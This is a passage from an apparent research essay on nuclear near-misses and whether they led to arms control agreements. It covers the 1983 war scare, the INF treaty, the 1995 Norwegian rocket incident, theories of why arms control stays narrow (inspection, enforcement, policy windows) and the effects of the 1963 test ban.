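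Several of the agreements came instead from larger negotiations. The two 1971 agreements came out of SALT and the 1988 agreement out of START, much as the original hotline had come out of the disarmament plans of 1962. Governments can also accept more substantial limits before anything has gone badly wrong. The Option Space gives the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as examples.

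The two superpowers signed agreements so often that some would have followed near-misses by chance. About 63 per cent of the dates between the signing of the hotline memorandum in June 1963 and that of the 1988 agreement were followed within five years by another agreement from this list. Three of the four Soviet-American near-misses in the table were too, but four cases are too few to distinguish 75 per cent from 63. Records of what worried the negotiators, such as the American protests over the *Walker*, are better evidence of a link.

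### How the evidence is biased

The result depends heavily on the five-year limit. A ten-year limit would raise the count from six of the nine to eight, by adding the US-China defence telephone and the India-Pakistan agreements that came after Kargil. A three-year limit would cut it to three: the 1983 scare, Brasstacks and the standoff of 2001–02. That would exclude the naval collisions and the Norwegian rocket, which have some of the best evidence of a link. The table counts the naval agreement from the crash near the *Essex*. Counting from the *Walker* collisions, five years and two weeks before the signing, would put it outside the five-year limit.

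Writers also tend to remember near-misses that led to something. The Option Space chose its cases partly because people who discuss AI governance often refer to them, and the better-known events in the table have the same problem. A list drawn up for another purpose is a fairer sample. To test whether larger arsenals bring more crises, Costlow (2015), in *Do more nukes really mean more nuclear crises?*, lists the times the United States or the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on alert. He found no such pattern. His list contains 13 separate crises between 1946 and 1983.

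Cuba clearly led to agreements. The Berlin crisis of 1961 may have helped, and the effect of the 1983 scare is disputed. The other ten crises led to no comparable agreement, and two of them set diplomacy back. The shooting down of an American U-2 in 1960 wrecked the Paris summit, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the start of SALT. Costlow's list is an imperfect substitute, because it includes some alerts that were deliberate signals and carried little danger, and it leaves out accidents such as the false alarms of 1979–80. But it suggests that the table's six out of nine is too high.

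Secrecy has probably hidden other failures. Lewis and colleagues had to assemble their cases of near nuclear use from declassified documents, testimony and interviews. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that some Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack under cover of a NATO exercise in 1983, but the public could not read the review until 2015. Officials can act on an incident they keep secret, as the Soviet navy may have done when it worried about its young captains, but voters and legislators cannot, nor can a rival government that never learns how close forces came to firing. Near-misses since the 1990s are the most likely to be unknown, because many of the relevant records are still closed.

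## Has a near-miss ever led to deep cuts or shared control?

The war scare of 1983 is the near-miss most often credited with leading to deep cuts. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch, but that treaty owed more to a new Soviet leader than to the scare. The Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 came closest to producing a joint institution, a centre in Moscow where Russian and American officers would have compared warning data together, but the centre never opened.

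### The autumn of 1983

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that it would let the United States strike first and survive the retaliation. NATO was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, where they would be minutes from Soviet territory. Then, on 1 September, the Soviets shot down the South Korean airliner.

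On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated that five missiles were on their way from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of nuclear release procedures. That year it used new message formats, and its script moved forces from normal readiness to general alert, according to a British report that the National Security Archive has published. The Soviet 4th Air Army went on alert, and American signals intelligence later indicated that this included preparing nuclear weapons for immediate use. Leonard Perroots, the American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, did not recommend raising the American alert in response.

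The American review of 1990, based on more than 75 interviews, concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that the Soviet intelligence project for detecting a coming attack was far from working in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The CIA admitted it did not know how real the Soviet fear was or how much Soviet agencies had exploited it. The alert makes complete calm hard to believe, but one air army's precautions do not show that the leaders in Moscow were close to ordering a strike.

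### Did it change Reagan's mind?

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that Reagan turned from confrontation to conciliation by January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. She attributed the change to shocks in autumn 1983 that made him fear an accidental war. Arms Control Wonk's *The Turn* (2009) also dates the change to late 1983.

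The best evidence is Reagan's diary. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them no American intended it. According to the National Security Archive, he later wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat." On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war.

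Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, however, said in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that Americans should ignore them either way. The diary deserves more weight because Reagan wrote it at the time. But he could not have been reacting to Petrov's false alarm, which the Soviets kept secret, and American intelligence did not yet understand what the 4th Air Army's alert meant. Reagan knew about Soviet fears more generally, partly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. That October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and written that it left him greatly depressed.

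Reagan had also made some of his main offers before the scare. In 1981 he proposed that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and in 1982 he suggested new confidence-building measures. The events of 1983 probably made him more eager to talk and more willing to believe that the Soviets were afraid, but they did not give him the idea of cutting missiles.

### From risk reduction to Reykjavik

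The idea of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers also predated the scare. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed them in an interim report several months before that autumn's crises. The senators wanted the two sides to use the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents such as nuclear terrorism. After the scare they sponsored a Senate resolution urging Reagan to negotiate, and he and Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to begin expert talks.

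The centres that the two governments agreed to set up in September 1987 were much more modest. They mainly carry the notices that other agreements require. CIA reports from the talks record that the Americans proposed wider roles and the Soviets refused, contrary to some Americans' suspicion that Reagan's officials had shrunk the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. The centres have still been useful in emergencies. On 11 September 2001, with the Pentagon's military link down, the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that the American alert was not aimed at Russia.

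Reagan and Gorbachev discussed far larger cuts at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in outline to halve their long-range weapons and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. On the second afternoon the Americans proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, while the Soviets wanted to include long-range bombers and cruise missiles. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied that they could do that.

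Reagan and Gorbachev left without an agreement because Gorbachev insisted on confining tests of Reagan's missile defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but offered to share the defences once they worked. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the Americans would not even share oil-drilling or dairy equipment. This was the closest the two leaders came to pooling military technology, and they had no plan for doing it.

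In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits on missile defence as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. On 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and kept a permanent watch outside a missile plant in each country. Khrushchev had refused to allow even a few inspections a year to check a test ban.

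The treaty abolished a whole class of weapons and required extensive verification, but the missiles it covered carried only a few per cent of the two sides' warheads. Before destroying a missile, each government could also remove the nuclear device and keep it, much as the Soviet Union had kept the warheads it withdrew from Cuba.

### Why the missiles went

Little followed soon after Reagan changed, though more should have if the war scare caused the treaty by changing him. The Soviets walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, and did not return to any talks on nuclear cuts until March 1985. In between, the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March. Over the next three years, Reagan's terms for the missiles hardly changed, but the Soviet position changed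 almost completely.

The scare may have influenced Gorbachev too. In 1983 Anatoly Chernyaev, who later became his chief foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that the world could perish through "a nervous breakdown" of one superpower leader. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think this fear may have contributed to the later Soviet search for restraint, but they connect the entry to the shooting down of the airliner, not to Able Archer. Gorbachev also had Chernobyl in mind at Reykjavik, less than six months after the reactor exploded.

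The Soviet economy gave him another reason. He wanted to reform it while the military took a very large share of its output, and in 1986 the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed. Destroying missiles that the Soviet Union had already paid for saved little, so the economic argument explains his interest in ending the arms race better than it explains this treaty.

The American build-up better explains the terms. Moscow rejected Reagan's 1981 offer when NATO had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade, and accepted something very close to it once Pershing IIs could hit Soviet command posts. But the build-up also added to the danger. According to a CIA report published by the National Security Archive, the Pershing IIs gave Moscow an added incentive to strike first if it thought a NATO nuclear attack was imminent. Missile defence, the most ambitious part of the build-up, also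 prevented a much larger agreement at Reykjavik.

The war scare was therefore a contributing cause. It helped make Reagan a willing partner by the time Gorbachev came to power, and the treaty might have taken longer without it. But there is no good evidence that it would have led to the treaty had Gorbachev's predecessors stayed in power.

### The coup of 1991

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a better candidate for a near-miss that led to deep cuts, though it is less often discussed. Hardliners held Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and took the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup collapsed within three days. Lewis and colleagues include it among their cases of near nuclear use because the Soviet command system had broken down.

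On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. He invited Gorbachev to do the same, and Gorbachev largely did so eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

The coup affected the timing, because Washington feared that Moscow might lose control of its weapons. But many of the American weapons were meant to stop an invasion of Western Europe by the Warsaw Pact, which had dissolved that July. Each president could therefore give up weapons that his armed forces no longer much needed, without waiting for proof that the other side had done the same. The drawback of moving so quickly was that neither government accepted inspections, so Washington has never been able to verify how many weapons Russia destroyed.

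### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the warning never reached the radar crews. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site, and on radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile, which could have exploded high above Russia to blind its radars before a larger attack.

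President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger at three out of ten. He told Russia Matters, in *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, that somebody may have staged the briefcase scene for him a day later, and that Russia would not have launched in response to a single missile. Podvig's view is more convincing because it is based on how the Russian system worked, and because the Kremlin had reasons to exaggerate. Russia's army was struggling in Chechnya, and the story reminded the West that Russia was still a nuclear power.

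Even so, the rocket drew attention to how few working satellites Russia had, too few to watch all the places from which American missiles might come. Russian and American officials had discussed sharing warning data since the early 1990s, but the incident "did spark broader interest", an American official said in the American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*. In September 1998, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed in principle to share the data.

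### A shared warning centre

Moscow suspended the talks in the spring of 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Fear of computer failures at the turn of the millennium then led the two militaries to try the idea. From 21 December to 16 January, eighteen Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado. The experiment went well, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to build a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

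Sixteen Americans and seventeen Russians were to staff it around the clock, side by side. When an American satellite or radar detected a launch, a map on the American display would show the time, the place, the general type of missile and its direction, usually within about a minute. For a ballistic missile it would add the predicted time and area of impact. The Russians would display their own detections in the same way. If a Russian officer saw something alarming, he could ask the American next to him, who had a secure line to his own commanders.

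The American Presidency Project's *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000) covered every ballistic missile and space launch by the two countries, but other countries' missiles only if they threatened one of the parties or could cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Officials said they wrote the rule on other countries' missiles with the Norwegian rocket in mind, though it relied on Americans recognising that a launch they knew to be harmless might frighten Russians.

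The two sides would have operated the centre jointly, but each would have kept its own satellites and radars, owned the equipment it brought, filtered its data before sharing it and decided alone whether to fire. John Steinbruner complained in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that the centre would report only whether a launch involved one object or several, when a commander would most need to know the exact size of an attack. The physicist Geoffrey Forden doubted that Russian officers would trust American data in a crisis, and proposed helping Russia repair its own warning system instead. The centre would have been most useful in a case like 1995, when neither side suspected the other of planning an attack.

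It never opened. The two presidents had agreed to split the costs but left taxes for later, and barred construction until they settled who would pay for any damage. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the building work. American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects in Russia, Fox News reported in 2001. President George W. Bush's new administration put the project under review, and the chosen building, a former kindergarten, stood empty.

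The legal problem could be solved, since the two governments settled the same dispute for a plutonium disposal project in 2006. But by then a larger dispute was blocking the centre. Russian officials told Arms Control Today in April 2007 that the centre's fate depended on whether the United States put missile interceptors in Poland (*U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*). In June 2008 lawyers were still discussing who would be liable if a drunken visitor smashed the computers (State Department, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting*, 2008). The Obama administration tried again without success, and in May 2026 Small Wars Journal published a proposal to revive the idea and include China.

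The hotline had avoided these problems because each government ran its own terminal on its own soil. A shared centre put American soldiers, contractors and equipment under Russian law, so even a modest joint institution needed years of negotiation on matters unrelated to nuclear war. Neither government wanted the centre enough to finish that work, and the rocket that had made it seem urgent soon faded from memory.

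### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil built a working joint nuclear institution without being prompted by a near-miss. In the 1970s they were rivals under military rule, and both had nuclear programmes that could have led to a bomb. Each secretly developed a way to enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. After civilians took power in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, the two presidents visited each other's previously secret enrichment plants. In July 1991 the governments promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants for the agency. That December both countries accepted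 inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The joint agency falls short of what the Baruch Plan would have created, because each country still owns and runs its plants, but it gives each country regular access to its former rival's most sensitive ones. The two countries had advantages that the superpowers lacked. Neither had a bomb to give up, their rivalry had never come close to war in the nuclear age, and their new civilian governments wanted to bring their own militaries' programmes under control.

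The claim that near-misses yield only narrow agreements is therefore too strong for cuts. The 1991 coup hastened large cuts, and the 1983 scare probably helped bring about another. In both cases, other changes also made the weapons easier to give up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved before the coup, and after the scare Gorbachev replaced the leaders who had walked out of the missile talks. The claim does hold for shared control. No near-miss has led rivals to put weapons under joint ownership or command, and the most they agreed to after one was a room with shared screens, which they never built.

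## Why do rivals settle for narrow agreements?

The hotline, the 1963 test ban and the 1972 naval agreement all worked without foreign inspectors in either country. Most proposals that needed inspectors, from the Baruch Plan to the comprehensive test ban, failed. Some political scientists say this is because agreements are hard to check and enforce. Others look at what leaders fear, which draft agreements are ready and who holds power on the other side.

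### Inspectors see too much

Arms races are expensive and often leave rivals roughly where they started, so both would gain by agreeing to stop, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to give inspectors unrestricted access because an inspector looking for banned weapons on a military base also learns how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state that meant to comply could prove it by granting that access.

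They model the problem as a game in which state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. B's programme costs *k* a year and succeeds in any given year with probability λ. If it succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which inspections increase. Both states value next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's. *S* is what the two would jointly save by avoiding conflict, which in this model includes an arms race. *G* is how much better off B would be armed than caught and punished. A can deter B if

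δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the largest loss A can make B expect from cheating, and the right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

The deal must also be safe for B. Inspections may show A so much that it would rather attack, or race ahead, than keep the deal. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly. Each state must do at least as well under the deal as it would by breaking it in these ways.

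An invented example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing benefits worth 20 points a year and δ is 0.8, which makes the whole future worth 100. Without a deal they fall into an arms race worth 60 to A and 30 to B, so *S* is 10. B's programme costs 4 points a year and has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would raise B's share to 80, so *G* is 50. To deter B, A must detect at least 37.5 per cent of failed attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only 20 per cent, it needs inspectors.

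Now suppose that B loses a point for every point of military advantage that inspectors give A. To keep the deal, A must receive at least 60 points plus its new advantage. B must receive at least 35, because expelling the inspectors and arming openly would be worth that much to it. There are only 100 points to share, so A's advantage cannot exceed 5. Each point of advantage also raises the detection rate needed to deter B by 2.5 percentage points, because it leaves A with less to offer.

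In the table, each extra ten percentage points of detection gives A 2.5 points of advantage if inspections are revealing and 1 point if they are discreet.

| Failed attempts A detects | A's advantage, revealing inspections | Result | A's advantage, discreet inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no inspectors) | 0 | B cheats | 0 | B cheats |
| 40% | 5 | B cheats | 2 | B cheats |
| 50% | 7.5 | B cheats and is too exposed | 3 | Deal holds |
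| 70% | 12.5 | B is too exposed | 5 | Deal holds |
| 80% | 15 | B is too exposed | 6 | B is too exposed |

If inspections are revealing, A can deter B from cheating only by detecting about 67 per cent of failed attempts, but B is safe only if A detects no more than 40 per cent, so no detection rate works for both. If inspections are discreet, any rate from about 43 to 70 per cent works. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave A no advantage, some rate would always work, however much B was tempted to cheat.

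A near-miss makes war more frightening, but it does not improve satellites or make inspections less revealing. In this model it can still help by making the alternative to a deal look worse. If A and B each came to value conflict 5 points less, whether or not B had armed, even the revealing inspections would support a deal at any detection rate from about 31 to 80 per cent. But a frightened state may also worry more about what inspectors could tell an attacker. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year soon after the Cuban crisis and withdrew the offer seven months later. A secret 1963 American paper that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives concluded that Soviet officials mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for a first strike.

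The trade-off explains some behaviour that otherwise looks like guilt. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while helping his opponents. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to know.

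In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and in SALT I the two governments froze launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see launchers. The Soviets had also caught up by then, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead.

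In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have inspected a breakfast cereal factory. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Because the two missiles had identical first stages, American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's gate that measured the second stage and revealed little else. This made inspections there much more like the discreet ones in the table.

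The strongest objection is that governments may complain about inspection when they do not want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats whether adversaries will negotiate at all as a question that comes before enforcement. David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that expects to win an arms race should prefer an agreement that gets the same result for less money. But its rival would have to accept permanent inferiority, which Khrushchev was unwilling to do.

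### Bargaining and punishment

Rivals have to choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one, and they will disagree over which is best. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) shows how this can delay a deal that both sides want. If rivals expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce because each can punish cheating later. But each also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for longer.

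In June 1955 Secretary of State Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He argued that American military potential gave the United States its greatest bargaining power and "should not be cheaply relinquished". That is a reason to hold out for better terms even if inspection works perfectly. In the SALT I talks, the hardest disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

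Fearon's argument implies that a broad settlement should stall for years while rivals settle narrower matters, where the terms affect the balance of power less. This pattern fits the disarmament talks well. He also points out that the 1963 treaty was self-enforcing, since either side could detect a test in the atmosphere and respond with its own. Fearon accepts that poor monitoring prevented some serious bargaining before satellites, but he thinks the terms were usually the larger obstacle.

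That balance may not hold elsewhere. Drezner (2000) found that coalitions of countries imposing economic sanctions usually failed at enforcement, as firms and governments broke ranks after agreeing. In sanctions coalitions, unlike arms talks, many private firms can profit by defecting. Rivals in arms control may also abandon a proposal early because they know they could never enforce it, and historians who study only the negotiations will miss those cases.

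In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that enforcement is the main limit on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Because governments mostly keep their treaties, some scholars have concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging a school orchestra by counting its mistakes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may avoid making more mistakes by switching to easier music.

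In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. To support a 5 per cent cut, each need only threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever would support a cut of only about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty.

By this measure, much Cold War arms control was shallow. SALT II would have allowed the number of land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads to rise by 40 per cent by 1985. The 1963 treaty left both governments free to test underground, so the threat that the other side would resume atmospheric tests was enough to enforce it. A state could gain far more by cheating on a pooling plan, so it would have needed the much harsher punishments Baruch proposed.

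Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, argue that states usually break treaties because the wording is vague or because they lack the means to comply. They recommend more openness, technical help and better ways to settle disputes. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are evidence against their explanation. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and the United States missed most Japanese violations. Coe and Vaynman treat the same treaties as a success for monitoring without inspectors, because nobody could hide the construction of a battleship. Both accounts can be right, since spies could count ships more easily than they could judge their weight.

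The intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. It abolished a class of weapons but named no penalty for cheating. They answer that Soviet politics had changed so much that the treaty may have required less change from Moscow than it seemed to. That is plausible, but a treaty's depth is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty.

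### Whatever draft is ready

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how the US government takes up new ideas. Specialists keep proposals alive for years while problems come and go and political moods shift. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government opens what he called a policy window, and an advocate can present an old proposal as the solution to a new problem. The window soon closes, so officials mostly choose from proposals that already exist.

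If the same is true of rivals, an agreement after a near-miss should closely resemble an earlier draft, and should come sooner when one exists. The hotline and the test ban fit, because both were in American drafts before October 1962 and took effect within a year of the crisis. Agreement took longer where governments had to work out new rules: five years after the naval collisions of May 1967 and about four after Brasstacks. The Norwegian rocket incident fits less well, because officials had been discussing shared warning data since the early 1990s but needed more than three years after the launch to agree even in principle.

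Policy windows don't fully explain why rivals settle for narrow agreements, because much more ambitious drafts were also ready in October 1962. The American plan for general disarmament was six months old, and diplomats in Geneva were already discussing it. Kingdon would answer that proposals survive only if they seem workable and acceptable to the people who decide. For rivals, that again raises the problems of inspection and enforcement. A crisis can therefore help explain why the hotline came in 1963 rather than 1973, but not why the Peace Force was never created. Kingdon also studied one government, whereas an arms agreement needs a window to open in two capitals at once.

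### What leaders learn

Joseph Nye's *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987) distinguishes simple learning, in which leaders use new information to pursue the same goals by better means, from complex learning, in which they change their goals. The hotline is a clear case of simple learning, because both governments had discovered that their messages were too slow and bought faster equipment. Pooling would have required complex learning, because each government would have had to stop thinking of its own weapons as its best protection.

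Michael Cohen argues in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) that leaders of new nuclear powers tend to take risks until they believe they are on the brink of nuclear war, and that the fear they feel then makes them much more cautious. After 1962, Khrushchev did not try again to force the West out of Berlin. Cohen finds a similar change in Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, after the standoff with India in 2001–02.

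Fear of this kind should produce caution with or without an agreement, and it should fade when the frightened leader leaves office. Kennedy died thirteen months after the Cuban crisis, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him less than a year after that. Their successors inherited the hotline and the treaty but had not made the decisions of October 1962, and the Soviet missile force grew enormously under Brezhnev. Khrushchev himself drew a mixed lesson from the crisis, since he thought he had both escaped a war and won.

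Fear can also make leaders too ambitious to reach a deal. In *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) concludes that visions of doomsday drove much of what Reagan and Gorbachev offered each other at Reykjavik, and that they failed partly because they wanted agreements of different scope. Her study of about 40 negotiations finds that limiting an agreement's scope and duration makes it quicker to reach but less durable. That speed may help explain why officials usually prefer smaller agreements.

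### Change inside the other side

The last explanation is that political upheaval in a rival state makes agreements more likely, because other governments can no longer be sure how it will behave. Vaynman argues this in *Enemies in Agreement*, which counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. For example, a state that thinks a rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat will not sign anything. If a new leader lowers that to about 50 per cent, a deal may be worth trying, but only with close inspection. Vaynman calls this path risking. On the other path, hedging, states that used to trust each other become less sure and put their informal understandings in writing, with light monitoring.

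Her argument, unlike those based on fear or policy windows, predicts that change in a hostile state should lead to intrusive inspection. Gorbachev's rise and the 1987 treaty fit this prediction, as do Argentina and Brazil, which began inspecting each other's nuclear plants after civilians had replaced military rulers in both countries. Kennedy and Khrushchev were in charge both before and after the Cuban crisis, and their agreements involved no inspectors.

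The best objection to Vaynman's argument is that political upheaval is common and arms control is rare. Stalin died in 1953, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed no arms control treaty with inspections on Soviet soil for more than thirty years. Vaynman claims only that volatility makes agreement more likely, but a historian who knows that two states signed a treaty can nearly always find some unrest beforehand. Bush and Gorbachev's cuts of 1991 also fit her argument poorly, because they followed an attempted coup in the Soviet Union, a longtime adversary, but involved no inspection.

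The records of the 1987 treaty suggest that Soviet acceptance of inspection depended partly on political decisions. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning their weakness and disorganisation. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the old resistance to inspection had mainly been meant to hide Soviet weaknesses. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let Americans inside their missile factories, although the Americans had asked only to stand at the gate.

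Soviet factories and bases held much the same secrets as they had a few years earlier, but the new leaders thought exposing them would do less harm. In the model, this would mean that inspections gave A a smaller advantage than B had believed. The scanner also helped, though it mattered at least as much to the Americans, who had their own secrets to protect. Nobody in Moscow made a similar reassessment after October 1962, and Khrushchev still did not want foreigners to count his missiles.

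## What did the 1963 treaty lead to?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the open air, but all three countries kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step" (quoted on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, 2013). If he was right, this partial agreement made deeper ones more likely. It may instead have relieved public anger about fallout that might otherwise have pushed governments to stop testing altogether.

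### The price of ratification

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and in early August 1963 letters to Congress ran about fifteen to one against it. He also needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted to keep testing in every environment. Burr and Montford think the treaty would have failed if the Chiefs had opposed it.

In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the Soviet Union led in very large bombs, the two sides were about even in medium ones, and the United States was probably ahead in small ones. Under the treaty, the Soviets could catch up in small weapons by testing underground, but the Americans could not overtake them in large ones. The Chiefs accepted this because they had never thought the largest bombs important and expected the Soviets to gain little from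 secret tests. They also hoped the treaty would widen the split between Moscow and Beijing.

Their most serious reservation was political. They feared "a euphoria in the West" that would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence. They therefore asked for four safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
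- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Kennedy promised all four in a letter to the Senate's party leaders on 10 September. The promises helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009). The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

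Later governments kept some of these promises better than others. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests was expensive, and underground tests made it less necessary. President Gerald Ford reduced this readiness to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred any spending on it in 1993. The ban on atmospheric tests was by then secure enough that the United States gave up its preparations for leaving it. The underground programme, by contrast, continued until 1992.

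### More tests, less fallout

About two-thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests came after the treaty, according to the yearly counts in *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control.

| | Tests through 1962 | 1963 | 1964 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 47 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 0 | 494 |

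The American average rose from about 17 tests a year before 1963 to about 24 between 1964 and 1992. The Soviet average rose from about 16 to about 18. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another Washington group, notes that the Soviet total includes 116 "peaceful" explosions, for purposes such as digging reservoirs. All of these came after 1963, and without them the Soviet average fell to about 14. The two countries set off 175 explosions in 1962, and their highest combined total in any year after the treaty was 73, in 1968.

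Moving the tests underground greatly reduced the harm they did. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had fallen by more than 90 per cent by the end of the century. Some radioactive material still escaped. In January 1965 the Soviets dug a reservoir in Kazakhstan with a nuclear explosion, and debris reached Japan, although the treaty forbids explosions that spread debris beyond a country's own borders. The United States asked for an explanation but did not press the matter.

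France and China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford count 50 such French tests and 23 Chinese ones. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France announced the next year that it would move its tests underground. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. The treaty bound neither country, but it probably made their fallout harder to defend, since the three largest testers had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

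The treaty did not slow the growth of the arsenals. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the American stockpile rose from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, then declined slowly as the armed forces retired older weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from 3,350 in 1962 to roughly 40,000 in 1986.

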